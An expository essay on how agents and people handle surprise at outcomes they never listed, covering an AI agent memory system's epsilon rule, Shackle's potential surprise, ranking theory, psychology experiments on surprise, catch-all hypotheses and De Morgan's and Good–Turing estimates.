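Software that has to keep running usually needs a surprise value immediately, even for an unlisted outcome. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory system for AI agents built on language models. For each fact about a person or thing, Nous stores a set of possible values with probabilities. In one example, the values for a person's employer are Sarvam AI (0.87), Google (0.08) and "unknown" (0.05). When an observation names a value that is not in the set, Nous adds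 it with a small probability ε, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and then calculates the surprisal.

Singh uses 0.01 as an example of ε. In the urn, the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01 add up to 1.01, and dividing by this gives 0.594 for red, 0.396 for black and 0.0099 for yellow. The surprisal of yellow is then 6.7 bits. The general formula is log₂(1 + 1/ε), so the surprisal would be 3.5 bits if the designer chose 0.1 and 10 bits if the designer chose 0.001. The formula does not include the agent's earlier beliefs, so a yellow ball and an unheard-of employer both get 6.7 bits. A listed outcome with a credence of 0.001 has a higher surprisal than either.

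The repair gets learning started. If 0.01 is also the chance that a report is mistaken, a single report of a new employer raises its probability from about 1% to about 75%. But the 6.7 bits reflect a number the designer chose before anyone knew what the outcome would be, and the program applies that number only after the outcome has occurred. Nous takes the new entry's probability proportionally from all the old entries, not just from "unknown", which might seem the natural source. There is a separate dispute about how much probability an entry like "unknown" should get.

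Hampel would let the agent judge her own surprise after the event. He distinguishes the surprise she imagines beforehand, which requires her to have thought of the event, from her surprise on learning that it has happened. If she never thought of it, she looks back at what she knew. Her surprise may be small if she merely forgot a rather likely possibility. It is very large if she now considers the event possible but highly unlikely. It may be infinite if the event contradicts what she believed, and then she has to change her background beliefs or find an error in the observation.

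By this standard, a yellow ball might be only mildly surprising, since most people know that balls come in many colors. One of Hampel's examples is the Arctic warbler, which had exactly the same song in Poland and South China. To his "big surprise", its song in Japan was very different, and the Japanese birds turned out to be another subspecies. Unlike a fixed ε, a score given in hindsight can reflect what the agent knew, but it comes too late to help her make decisions before the outcome.

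### Shackle's potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a measure that people could use before making a decision, even if their list of possible outcomes was incomplete. He introduced one, called potential surprise, in *Expectation in Economics* (1949) and set out its axioms in a 1961 book. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) reproduces the axioms almost word for word. Shackle objected to probability because it divides a fixed total among rival outcomes. In a passage quoted in *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, he argues that these shares seem to lose their meaning if the number of rivals can grow indefinitely.

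Potential surprise is how surprised an agent would be if an outcome occurred while her view of the world was unchanged. It ranges from zero to a maximum. Zero means she considers the outcome perfectly possible and knows of no obstacle to it, the maximum means she rejects it absolutely, and values in between measure how strongly she disbelieves it.

Suppose the conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to control the prickly pear now has three outcomes in mind, all harmless to other plants. She scores them from 0 to 10 as follows.

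| Outcome | Potential surprise if it happens | Potential surprise if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The moth clears the cactus | 0 | 2 |
| The moth settles but leaves the cactus alone | 2 | 0 |
| The moth dies out | 5 | 0 |

The axioms determine the last column and constrain the one before it:

- "A or B" takes the lower of the two scores. The release fails if the moth leaves the cactus alone or dies out, so failure scores 2, because that is the least surprising way for it to come about. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would instead add up to 0.3.
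- The contradiction of an outcome takes the lowest score among its rivals. The rivals of "the moth clears the cactus" score 2 and 5, so she would be surprised to degree 2 if it did not happen.
- At least one outcome in a complete list must score zero, since something has to happen. Any number of them may.

Shackle's measure requires both columns to express belief. A zero in the first column means only that the agent does not disbelieve the outcome. The number in the second column is above zero, which means she positively believes that the moth will clear the cactus.

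Another rule applies when one question depends on another. Suppose it now occurs to her that the moth might become a pest on native plants, and she thinks this depends on the weather. A wet summer would surprise her to degree 3, and if the summer were wet, damage would surprise her to degree 1. A dry summer would not surprise her at all, but if it were dry, damage would surprise her to degree 4. She takes the higher number for each kind of summer, which is 3 for wet and 4 for dry, and then the lower of those two, so her surprise at damage to native plants is 3.

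She can now add a fourth row with a score of 3 and leave the other scores at 0, 2 and 5. With probabilities, she would have had to lower at least one of the old entries to keep the total at 1. Being able to add an outcome without changing the other scores is the main attraction of potential surprise for anyone with an incomplete list.

Scores in the second column depend on the scores of rival outcomes. If damage to native plants had scored only 1, it would have become the least surprising rival to "the moth clears the cactus", and her surprise at the moth failing to clear the cactus would have dropped from 2 to 1. She would have believed less firmly in success, even though success itself still scored zero. Derbyshire writes that disbelief in one possibility "has no bearing" on disbelief in another, but this is true only of the first column.

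Shackle's scores also lose information that probabilities keep. The person at the urn would give both red and black a score of zero, so the scores wouldn't show that red is more likely. Shackle might not have minded, because he designed the measure for decisions that nobody can repeat, such as founding a business. In his theory, the decision-maker focuses on the gain and the loss that stand out most to her, given their size and how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's example, an investment's pair is a gain of $25,000, with a surprise score of about 4 out of 10, and a loss of $10,000, with a score of about 3. She chooses between investments by comparing their pairs.

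### Counter-expected and unexpected events

Shackle distinguished outcomes with a high surprise score from outcomes with no score in a footnote to the 1952 edition of his book, which Cardim de Carvalho quotes in *Equilibrium and coordination with Shacklean expectations* (1992). A person has considered a counter-expected event and given it a high degree of potential surprise. An unexpected event is one "which has entirely escaped attention" and formed no part of any hypothesis. Ruled-out outcomes are the extreme case of counter-expected events, and unlisted outcomes are unexpected events.

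Shackle thought that an unexpected event could damage a person's expectations more than a counter-expected one. She learns from a counter-expected event that she misjudged something, but an unexpected one makes her realize that she was unaware of how much she did not know. Cardim de Carvalho suggests that an unexpected event may leave her unable to act until she has worked out new hypotheses. He expects a milder reaction to a counter-expected event if it is close to what she considered perfectly possible, because she can then adjust her theory without replacing it.

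So potential surprise, despite its name, does not measure surprise at unlisted outcomes any more than surprisal does. Someone has to think of an outcome before she can score it. What Shackle offers for the rest is a residual hypothesis, a catch-all that covers every answer she has not specified, with a single score of its own. (Hampel complains that Shackle seems to avoid the phrase "or any other", but the 1961 axioms include exactly this.)

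### Levi and Spohn

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the measure to study inference, especially when an inquirer may reject a hypothesis. In *Potential surprise* (1984), he reformulates it along lines he first followed in 1966 and argues that its most interesting application is not the one Shackle had in mind. In the simplest version of Levi's account, from his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*, the inquirer lists n rival answers and rejects any with a credence below q/n, where q, between 0 and 1, represents her boldness. The potential surprise of an answer is 1 minus the value of q at which she begins to reject it, or zero if she would not reject it at any q.

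Suppose she gives red 0.5, black 0.4 and "some other color" 0.1. With three answers, the threshold for rejection is q/3. She begins to reject "some other color" when q passes 0.3, so its potential surprise is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Red and black are both above 1/3 and score zero. Levi derives Shackle's scores from ordinary credences, but the scores now depend on how many answers she lists. If she splits "some other color" into yellow and everything else, with 0.05 each, the threshold becomes q/4 and both score 0.8. By the rule for "or", the score for "some other color" also rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although her credence in it is still 0.1.

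Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, published in 1988, has the same basic structure as Shackle's theory. It gives every possibility a rank, with zero for those the agent does not disbelieve and higher numbers for those she disbelieves more strongly. At least one possibility has rank zero, and "A or B" takes the lower of the two ranks. But for "A and B", Shackle takes the higher of the two scores along a route, while Spohn adds the rank of A to the rank of B given A. Damage to native plants in a wet summer would therefore rank 3 + 1 = 4 for Spohn, against 3 for Shackle.

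Because ranks combine by addition, Spohn can update them by subtraction. If the conservationist finds that the cactus is still standing, she drops the first outcome in her table, which leaves ranks of 2 for the moth that ignores the cactus and 5 for the moth that dies out. She then subtracts 2 from both, which gives 0 and 3. This rule is the counterpart of conditioning and fails in the same cases. It fails for an outcome she considers impossible, because the rank is infinite and infinity minus infinity is undefined, and for an outcome she never thought of, because there is no rank to subtract.

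### Whether a score for the unthought-of means anything

The residual hypothesis is therefore the only part of Shackle's theory that bears directly on unlisted outcomes, and it is hard to see what its score could rest on. Earl (2023), in *Shackle’s analysis of choice under uncertainty*, describes disbelief as coming from imagining things that could prevent an outcome. An agent cannot imagine what would prevent an outcome she has not thought of. She might give the residual a score of zero because she knows of nothing in its way, but the residual is a rival to every outcome on her list. By the rule for contradictions, she could then have no positive belief in any of them. If she gives it a higher score, she needs some reason for choosing that number over another, such as 3 rather than 6.

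Derbyshire's defense starts from the problem that a residual hypothesis creates for probability. Shackle considered it an "insidious fallacy" to suppose that a residual hypothesis could by itself rescue a probabilistic analysis, because nobody knows how much probability to give it. If the analyst reserves too little, Derbyshire argues, she has to cut the probabilities of known outcomes as new ones emerge, and policymakers may stop paying attention to a dangerous outcome whose probability has been cut. Potential surprise scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so new outcomes can come out of the residual, and the residual's score can change, without altering the scores of outcomes already listed. She would revise those only if the new information affected her reasons for them.

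This deals with the bookkeeping but not with the lack of information. By the rule for "or", the residual's score should equal the lowest score of anything it contains. If she had given the residual a 3, she could later list the damage to native plants separately, also with a 3, without changing any other score. If she then judged that the damage deserved only a 1, 3 would have been too high for the residual, and some of her firmer beliefs would weaken as well. She can still misjudge outcomes she hasn't thought of, but the mistake no longer affects every number on the list.

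The mathematics does not determine what the residual hypothesis's score means. In *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, Kwak uses the economist Donald Katzner's formal version of the theory, in which the empty set stands for the residual hypothesis. Katzner applies the rule for "or" only to nonempty sets, so the rule does not constrain the residual hypothesis's score. Kwak also concedes that, formally, an incomplete list does not differ meaningfully from a complete one, since both contain only the states that the decision-maker can currently imagine.

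Even a well-founded score for an unlisted outcome would be of limited use in Shackle's theory of choice. The decision-maker weighs each outcome's gain or loss along with its potential surprise, and she can't weigh the gain or loss of an outcome she can't describe.

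## How people notice that something does not fit

Someone who thinks an urn holds only red and black balls is surprised at once when she draws a yellow one, even though she had never assigned yellow a probability that a formula could use to calculate her surprise. She can be surprised because she compares the ball with her other beliefs, and she can do some of this after seeing it.

### Failed expectations and astonishment

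In the simplest case, she compares what she sees with something she was watching for. Suppose she expects a red ball and is checking for one. She sees a yellow ball, recognizes that it cannot be red, and is surprised by the mismatch. The strength of her surprise depends on how confident she was in what she was checking for, so with a credence of 0.6 in red, it is 0.6. She needs no credence in yellow, so an unlisted outcome can produce a mismatch as easily as a listed one. A black ball would also have produced a surprise of 0.6, so the mismatch shows that her expectation failed but not whether she had ever thought of the color that appeared.

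Some cognitive scientists use "astonishment" for a reaction that begins with the event: an agent sees a yellow ball drawn from an urn and then asks herself how plausible it was. She may recall an earlier judgment, such as that the urn contained no yellow balls. If she never made one, she has to work out an answer from background knowledge, such as that the urn was labeled as containing red and black balls and the first ten draws were all red or black. The strength of her astonishment is her credence that the event would not happen, so if she concludes that yellow had a 2% chance, it is 0.98. With an unlisted outcome, she has no earlier judgment to recall, so her astonishment depends entirely on what she works out afterward.

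Astonishment can occur without a mismatch. A telephone ringing inside the urn would astonish her, but the next ball could still be red.

Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, in *Surprise*, draw a similar distinction between misexpected events and events that are unexpected in the strict sense. Suppose Mary is waiting for Bob and hears a knock. She expects Bob to enter, but Bill does. His arrival is misexpected because it conflicts with a specific belief she had in mind. Now suppose Mary is expecting nobody and believes Bill is at a conference abroad when he walks in. His visit is unexpected in the strict sense because it conflicts only with a background belief. Shackle used "unexpected" more narrowly, for events that formed no part of any hypothesis, whereas Mary's belief that Bill is abroad already excludes his visit, even if she has never drawn that conclusion.

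### From interruption to revision

Meyer, Reisenzein and Schützwohl proposed a model of the whole process in 1997, which they call the cognitive-evolutionary model. It assumes that people interpret the world through schemas, which are informal theories about objects, situations and the usual course of events. An unconscious mechanism continually compares the active schemas with incoming information. If it detects a large enough conflict, several things follow:

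1. The person's current thoughts and actions are interrupted.
2. Her attention shifts to the event, and she feels surprised.
3. She checks that she saw or heard correctly, looks for a cause, and judges whether the event is good or bad for her and whether she needs to act.
4. If necessary, she revises the schema, so that a similar event will need less analysis next time.

In this model, a person can notice that an event does not fit a schema without having a list of possible surprises, much as a doorman can tell that a stranger is not on the guest list without having a list of strangers. The person also does not need to be thinking about the schema beforehand. Reisenzein and colleagues note that the event itself may activate the schema it violates.

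Most of the evidence comes from experiments that establish a pattern and then break it. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews these experiments. Participants see or hear a series of similar stimuli, and then, without warning, a shape changes color or a male voice becomes female. Most people report at least moderate surprise and respond more slowly on their task. They report no surprise if the same changes occurred during the earlier trials.

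People might respond more slowly only because they are examining the new stimulus. To separate interruption from attention, Horstmann had participants tap a key about eight times a second, which hardly competes with looking at a screen. Unexpected objects disrupted the tapping after as little as 200 milliseconds. In other experiments, people's eyes first reached a surprising object after about 400 milliseconds and then stayed on it longer than on an unsurprising one. The timings come from different tasks, but they fit the model's claim that interruption comes first.

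Experiments also provide evidence for the later steps. Changed stimuli that appeared for only 100 milliseconds did not slow people down or draw their attention, although most participants said they had seen them. Horstmann and Becker attribute this to people having no time to verify what they had seen. In two other experiments, participants rated a series of faces, the last of which was a secretly taken picture of themselves. Most said they had tried to explain it, and most either looked around for the camera or asked the experimenter about it. When experimenters repeat an unexpected change, people find it much less surprising the second time, which suggests that they have revised their schemas.

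Surprise is harder for an onlooker to detect. Only about 10% of participants in the pattern-breaking experiments showed any part of the classic expression of raised eyebrows, wide eyes and open mouth. In another study, about 30% did so when they left the laboratory and found themselves in a room they had never seen. This study probably came closest to testing an unlisted outcome, because participants in the others already knew that shapes come in different colors and that women speak.

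### Improbable or hard to explain

Many psychologists think that the less probable an event seemed, the more surprising it is. In one of Reisenzein's experiments, people answered quiz questions, said how certain they were, and then rated their surprise at the correct answers. For the average participant, the correlation between surprise and unexpectedness was 0.78.

Low probability cannot be the whole explanation, however. If seven equally good runners compete, each has a 14% chance, and nobody is amazed when one of them, Erik, wins. Teigen and Keren found that people can be more surprised by his victory when his chance is higher but he has to beat a strong favorite. Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso therefore proposed a formula that compares the outcome with its most probable rival:

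surprise = log₂(1 + probability of the most probable outcome − probability of what happened)

If seven runners have equal chances, Erik's victory scores 0. If he has a 20% chance and the favorite has 70%, it scores log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58. In the urn example, black scores 0.26, and yellow scores 0.68 if the person decides afterward that it had no chance. Unlike surprisal, the score stays finite at zero probability, but the person still has to assign yellow a probability of zero.

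Foster and Keane argue instead, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. A missing wallet immediately brings theft and carelessness to mind, but a missing belt is harder to explain and therefore more surprising. Their eight experiments used short stories with surprising endings, and in most of the experiments participants rated their surprise from 1 to 7.

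| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Known or less-known kinds of ending | Surprise of 3.74 or 5.19 |
| 2 | 40 | Story with or without a partial explanation | Surprise of 2.90 or 4.41 |
| 3 | 40 | Explaining the ending first, or answering comprehension questions | Surprise of 4.40 or 5.27 |
| 4 | 60 | The same two tasks, with routine or unusual settings | Surprise of 5.09 or 5.56; the setting made no difference |
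| 5 | 40 | Giving one explanation or three, for known endings | Surprise of 3.17 or 3.75 |
| 6a | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | 1.73 or 1.48 explanations per story |
| 6b | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | Surprise of 4.52 or 5.37 |
| 6c | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | No reliable difference in estimated probability |

The gap between known and less-known endings was large throughout. In one story, a woman dries herself after a swim and finds that her skin has turned red in the known version and turquoise in the less-known one. But this gap is weak evidence for choosing between the theories, because Foster and Keane classified the endings by asking people whether each fell "within the range of reasonable outcomes", which is close to asking whether it was probable. Participants in experiment 6c gave the known endings an average probability of 37% and the less-known ones 10%.

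Experiment 5 is better evidence, because the stories were identical for both groups. People who had to think of three explanations for a known ending were more surprised by it than people who had to think of one, while the less-known endings scored about 5.7 in both groups. The keywords also help to separate the theories. In one story, a man sitting in a French café sees either his next-door neighbor walk by or a rhino charge through. "Copycat" helps to explain the neighbor and "circus" the rhino. Swapping the words made the endings more surprising without reliably changing their estimated probability. However, different people rated surprise and probability, there were only eight stories, and the probability ratings depended heavily on which versions of the stories a participant received, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect on probability.

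Reisenzein and colleagues reply that surprise can vary while the explanation stays the same. People are more surprised when a stimulus changes in several ways than when it changes in only one, although the explanation in both cases is that the experimenter did it. Children found one such change much harder to explain than adults did, but were no more surprised. A mathematical puzzle can also feel difficult without being surprising.

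Foster and Keane's main theoretical objection is that people cannot list every possible outcome in advance and give each a probability. News of Michael Jackson's death shocked newspaper readers, though none of them had formed an expectation that he was still alive. Reisenzein and colleagues agree that people often have no such expectation beforehand, but say that people can derive one from background knowledge once they hear the news. A partial explanation of the outcome would then reduce surprise by raising the probability that people derive for it.

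Both theories therefore allow surprise at an unlisted outcome, and in both, much of the processing behind surprise happens after the event. But Foster and Keane's theory predicts mild surprise at the yellow ball, which is easy to explain since someone could have put it there. The other theory predicts much stronger surprise if the person firmly believed that every ball was red or black, because the yellow ball conflicts with that belief.

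### Whether the event has to matter

Any sequence of five roulette numbers is as improbable as any other, but five 17s in a row would amaze the players, while 17, 4, 30, 22 and 9 would not. Baras and Na'aman explain such differences in *What Makes Something Surprising?* by arguing that a fact merits surprise, whether or not the person feels it, to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to her. A fact is unexpected in this sense if she did not expect it and had no good reason to.

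They illustrate this with a couple, the Robinsons, who won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. Strangers have no reason to be surprised, because some couple or other was likely to win. But the same win could merit surprise in four ways:

- It is personally significant if the Robinsons are your friends.
- It is morally significant if they had promised the money to vaccine research and it led to a vaccine.
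- It is epistemically significant, meaning that it gives you reason to change important beliefs, if Nostradamus had predicted it.
- It is aesthetically significant if they won on their 53rd anniversary with their 533rd ticket, filled out at 5:33 p.m.

How significant an outcome is depends on the alternatives. If you hold most of the tickets in a lottery and win a fortune with number 822, that number was no more significant than your others, and you should have expected one of them to win.

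The yellow ball easily meets the first condition, since the person had no reason to expect yellow. It meets the second if she is trying to estimate what is in the urn, because a yellow ball undermines her assumptions and another red or black one would not. A passer-by who doesn't care about the urn has no reason to be surprised, even if nobody had listed yellow, so not every unlisted outcome merits surprise. Some listed outcomes also merit it, such as a friend winning the lottery.

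This account conflicts with Shackle's and Spohn's rules for combining events. The philosopher Martin Smith argues that it would be irrational to be surprised if a fair coin landed heads 92 times in a row. One toss landing heads is unsurprising, and he holds that two independent, unsurprising events are also unsurprising together. Shackle's rule gives the same result because it takes the higher of the two events' degrees of surprise, and both are zero. Spohn's rule adds the degrees, so the total is also zero. Baras and Na'aman reject the principle because someone can be ready for heads on each toss without expecting 92 in a row, and a long run is significant even though a single toss is not.

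The weak point in Baras and Na'aman's theory is how much counts as significant. Participants in the pattern-breaking experiments were surprised when a shape changed color, although nothing obvious was at stake. Baras and Na'aman could say that this surprise was not merited, since their theory is about when surprise is merited, not when it occurs. They could also say that the change gave participants a reason to revise their beliefs about the experiment, but then almost any unexpected event that people notice would count as significant.

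### Whether background beliefs are a hidden list

Baras and Na'aman imagine meeting a pink elephant in the botanical garden outside their office. The idea had never crossed their minds, but they say they had implicitly expected not to find one there. If that is right, background beliefs might form a hidden list of almost every outcome, and very few outcomes would be unlisted.

The hidden list cannot include everything that follows from a person's beliefs, or no mathematical result could surprise anyone who accepted the axioms. Baras and Na'aman give the example of 1/89, which equals 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 and so on, where the digits are the Fibonacci numbers. Later terms overlap because the numbers have more than one digit. This follows from ordinary arithmetic, but most people who know arithmetic don't expect it. So the hidden list contains at most what a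 person could work out quickly and easily if asked.

People also make little use of such a list when they try to think of surprises. Quinn, Campbell and Keane (2019), in *The Expected Unexpected & Unexpected Unexpected*, gave 127 people 20 everyday stories and asked what unexpected thing happened next. In one story, Louise takes money from a cash machine to go shopping. People typically answered that she lost the money or that the shop was closed. About three-quarters of the 2,540 answers reused objects already mentioned in the stories. Participants may have preferred likely mishaps to far-fetched ones, so the result does not show the limits of their imagination. But the example of the rhino in the café suggests that people can recognize far more events as out of place than they think of when asked.

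A useful test is to ask what a person would have said if someone had mentioned the outcome the day before. Someone asked about a pink elephant in the garden would have said at once that there would not be one. The conservationist who released a moth to control the prickly pear might well have agreed, if asked, that it could attack native plants. Early industrialists could not have answered a question about a global greenhouse effect.

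If answers a person could easily derive count as entries, the elephant and the damage to native plants were implicitly listed all along. The only unlisted outcomes are then those she lacks the concepts to describe, like the greenhouse effect, and those on which her beliefs give no answer either way. But an answer she could have given doesn't help her decide if she never considers the question. The conservationist chose as if the moth posed no danger to native plants, whatever she would have said if asked. For planning and assigning credences, all of these outcomes were unlisted because nobody had thought of them.

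## Setting probability aside for outcomes nobody has listed

An agent can keep using probabilities by adding a catch-all entry to her list, meaning "none of the above", and setting some probability aside for it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed this in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, in reply to an imagined critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report on the risks of nuclear power. The critic objects that the study's list of accidents is finite while the real list is infinite, and that the worrying accidents are the ones nobody thought of. The critic will therefore never trust the results, however carefully the analysts study the listed accidents.

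Kaplan and Garrick define a risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. They agree that any such set is incomplete, but they reject this as a reason not to build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. That is true, but some lists are less complete than others, and people have had much longer to find out what can go wrong at a coal plant than at a reactor.

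Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to add a category called "other", which contains every scenario not on the list. Analysts can then ask what probability it should have and look for evidence, as for any other category. They always know that no scenario in this category has happened yet, because they would have listed it if it had. Kaplan and Garrick would put this evidence into Bayes' theorem, the formula behind conditioning.

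Suppose an analyst thinks that accidents of unlisted kinds might happen once in 10, 100 or 1,000 reactor-years on average, and gives each rate a credence of one-third. She then learns that 300 reactor-years have passed without one. The probability of that record is almost zero at the first rate, about 5% at the second and 74% at the third, so her credences become roughly 0, 6% and 94%. She can learn little from the record about whether the rate is even lower, though. At one in 10,000, the record's probability would be 97%, not much higher than 74%, so her credence in that rate would depend mostly on what she believed beforehand.

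The count for "other" is also flawed as evidence, because analysts add each unlisted accident to the list when it happens, which keeps the count at zero. Suppose the 300 reactor-years had included 12 accidents, nine of them of kinds that nobody had listed. All nine would now be on the list and the count would still be zero, although the analysts would have good reason to expect more surprises. They would learn more from how often they have had to add to the list.

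### A hypothesis with no content

To apply Bayes' theorem, an agent needs a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis. The prior is her credence in the hypothesis before she sees the evidence, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Philosophers doubt that a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, can have either.

Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, explains why it is hard to assign a prior to the catch-all. Scientists judge a new theory's plausibility partly by qualities such as simplicity and scope, but nobody can judge a theory's simplicity without knowing its content. Another approach is to ask how someone would bet on the catch-all, but she might reasonably refuse. In physics, successful theories have repeatedly given way to ones nobody had imagined, which is a reason to give the catch-all a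 high prior there. Romanovskiy doubts that such reasoning helps with narrower questions, such as whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas.

The likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all is sometimes easy to find. If the only listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she is not, and the probability of a positive test under the catch-all is the test's false-positive rate. But suppose the listed hypothesis is the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, and the evidence is that a certain particle decayed in a certain way. The catch-all covers every rival theory nobody has formulated, and nobody can calculate how probable the decay would be if one of them were true.

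This gap affects the listed hypotheses as well. With two listed hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, a catch-all C and evidence E, the new credence in H₁ is

Cr′(H₁) = Cr(E | H₁)Cr(H₁) / [Cr(E | H₁)Cr(H₁) + Cr(E | H₂)Cr(H₂) + Cr(E | C)Cr(C)],

where Cr(E | H₁) is the likelihood of H₁. Without the last term, nobody can calculate the new credence in H₁. She can still calculate the ratio of H₁ to H₂, because both have the same denominator and it cancels out.

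The philosopher Abner Shimony, who pioneered the use of the catch-all in Bayesian philosophy of science in 1970, suggested not assigning it a probability. In his view, each investigation covers a limited area, and its probabilities apply only within that area. A credence of 0.8 in H₁ then means 0.8 assuming that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), whose version Romanovskiy prefers, keep the catch-all in the formula but give it symbols instead of numbers, so again only the ratios have definite values.

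Ratios can be badly misleading, as one of Wenmackers and Romeijn's own examples shows. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 20% chance of testing positive if the kitchen breaks the hygiene rules and a 1% chance if it follows them. All five test positive, which favors the dirty kitchen by (0.2/0.01)⁵, or 3.2 million to one. But this ratio compares two poor explanations, since even a dirty kitchen would produce five positives only once in 3,125 times. That prompts her to think of a third hypothesis, that her testing kit is contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives it the same prior as the dirty kitchen, it is now 3,125 times as probable as the dirty kitchen.

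In 1992 John Earman, another philosopher of science, considered what would happen if the catch-all did have a number. Scientists would give each new theory some of the catch-all's probability. Earman objected, first, that this reserve shrinks. If it starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth only 0.0002, which may be too little for it ever to catch up with the older theories. Second, the older theories keep all their probability, whereas in reality a new theory can make them less credible, as Einstein's special relativity did to the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham. Romanovskiy argues that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version avoids both problems, because it has no fixed reserve to exhaust and because a new theory can quickly overtake the old ones in the ratios.

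Shackle also objects that if a probabilistic residual is too small, a new scenario takes probability from the listed ones. Derbyshire directs this objection at Kaplan and Garrick, but it doesn't quite fit their calculation, which estimates how many times a year each kind of accident happens. These rates have no fixed total, so an analyst can add a new kind of accident without lowering the rates of the others. When outcomes do exclude one another, a likely new outcome is a good reason to expect the others less. Shackle's more serious objection is that nobody knows how much probability to reserve. This is hard to answer for the unrepeatable decisions he had in mind, but where people can repeat an observation many times, their record of past surprises gives them some basis for an estimate.

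### De Morgan's rule

Statisticians call the repeatable case the sampling of species problem. A naturalist in an unfamiliar region records each animal she sees and wants to know the chance that the next one will be a species she has not seen before. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces one answer to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who published it in 1838.

De Morgan started from a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's for a known number of kinds, t. If a kind has come up n times in N draws, Laplace gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(N + t) on the next draw. The person at the urn has drawn six red balls and four black and knows of two colors, so she would give red 7/12 and black 5/12, with nothing left over. De Morgan added 1 to the denominator:

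- a known kind has probability (n + 1)/(N + t + 1)
- a new kind has probability 1/(N + t + 1)

This gives red 7/13, black 5/13 and a new color 1/13.

De Morgan didn't justify the rule, and it wasn't clear that its probabilities would stay consistent over a series of draws. Zabell shows that they do by describing a second, imaginary urn that generates them. It starts with a red ball, a black ball and a ball called the mutator. On each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If it was colored, she adds another of the same color, and if it was the mutator, she adds a ball of a new color. After six red draws and four black, the urn holds seven red balls, five black and the mutator, 13 in all.

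If the eleventh draw is yellow, Zabell's urn gains one yellow ball, so yellow and another new color each have probability 1/14. De Morgan himself counted yellow as a known kind from then on, which raises t to 3 and gives yellow a probability of 2/15 and a new color 1/15.

The rule still contains an arbitrary number, the mutator's weight. If that weight, usually written θ, is not fixed at 1, the chance of a new color is θ/(N + t + θ). After the first ten draws, this chance is 29% if θ is 5 but under 1% if θ is 0.1. After a thousand draws, it is about half a percent or less in both cases. The rule therefore does not settle how much probability an agent should set aside at the start, but the chance depends less on her choice of θ as she sees more draws.

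### What exchangeability assumes

Someone who has never thought of yellow can't have a credence that the third ball will be yellow, but she can have a credence that it will match the first, or that it will match neither of the first two. Zabell therefore describes the draws only by which ones match. Red, red, yellow and green, green, purple both become "the first two match and the third is different".

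The central assumption is that these patterns are exchangeable, meaning that two patterns are equally probable if their groups have the same sizes. If exactly two of three balls share a color, they could be the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third, and these three patterns must have the same probability. De Morgan's rule satisfies this. If the agent starts with no known colors, the second ball matches the first with probability 1/2 and the third is then new with probability 1/3, so the first pattern has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. For the last pattern, the second ball is new with probability 1/2 and the third matches the second with probability 1/3, which also gives 1/6.

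This means the order of the draws carries no information and the agent has no reason to treat one unknown kind differently from another. The first condition fails if someone switches the urn halfway through, or if the economy changes while an economist is studying it. The second fails if some unknown kinds would come with a warning, as a naturalist might hear a bird before seeing it.

The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman showed in the 1970s that in an endless series of exchangeable draws, a new kind either never appears again or appears infinitely often. An agent who draws a first yellow ball therefore can't yet tell whether yellow will keep appearing. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1764, had already remarked that the first appearance of an event shows only that it is possible.

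### The Good–Turing estimate

De Morgan's rule ignores an important clue. If ten draws produce ten different colors, another new color seems very likely, but if they produce only two colors, it does not. For someone who started with no known colors, the rule gives 1/11 in both cases. According to Zabell, Alan Turing was apparently the first to notice, during the Second World War, that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on is useful evidence. Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, developed Turing's idea into what statisticians now call the Good–Turing estimate:

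chance that the next draw is a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of draws

The statistician Harris studied 1 minus this ratio as an estimate of a sample's coverage, the share of future draws that will belong to kinds already seen.

The estimate works because, if the agent had drawn one more ball, making N + 1 in all, the last ball would be a new kind exactly when its kind appeared only once among the N + 1. If the order of the draws carries no information, every ball is equally likely to be one of these singletons, so the chance that the last ball is new equals the expected number of singletons divided by N + 1. The agent hasn't made the extra draw, so she counts the singletons among the N balls she has and divides by N. On average this makes the estimate slightly too high, but the error is small when N is large. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 insects and 40 species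 appear only once, she can expect about 4% of her next catches to belong to new species.

The urn is a much harder case. After six red balls and four black, there are no singletons, so the estimate is 0. An agent who took it literally would treat her list as complete just before drawing the yellow ball. The estimate then rises to 1/11, but it drops back to 0 if the next ball is also yellow. Suppose the urn is really 54% red, 36% black and 10% yellow. About 35% of samples of ten would contain no yellow ball, and in nearly all of those the estimate would be 0 although the true chance of a new color was 10%.

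| Rule | 6 red, 4 black | The same, then 1 yellow | 10 different colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan, with red and black known at the start | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| De Morgan, with no colors known at the start | 9.1% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
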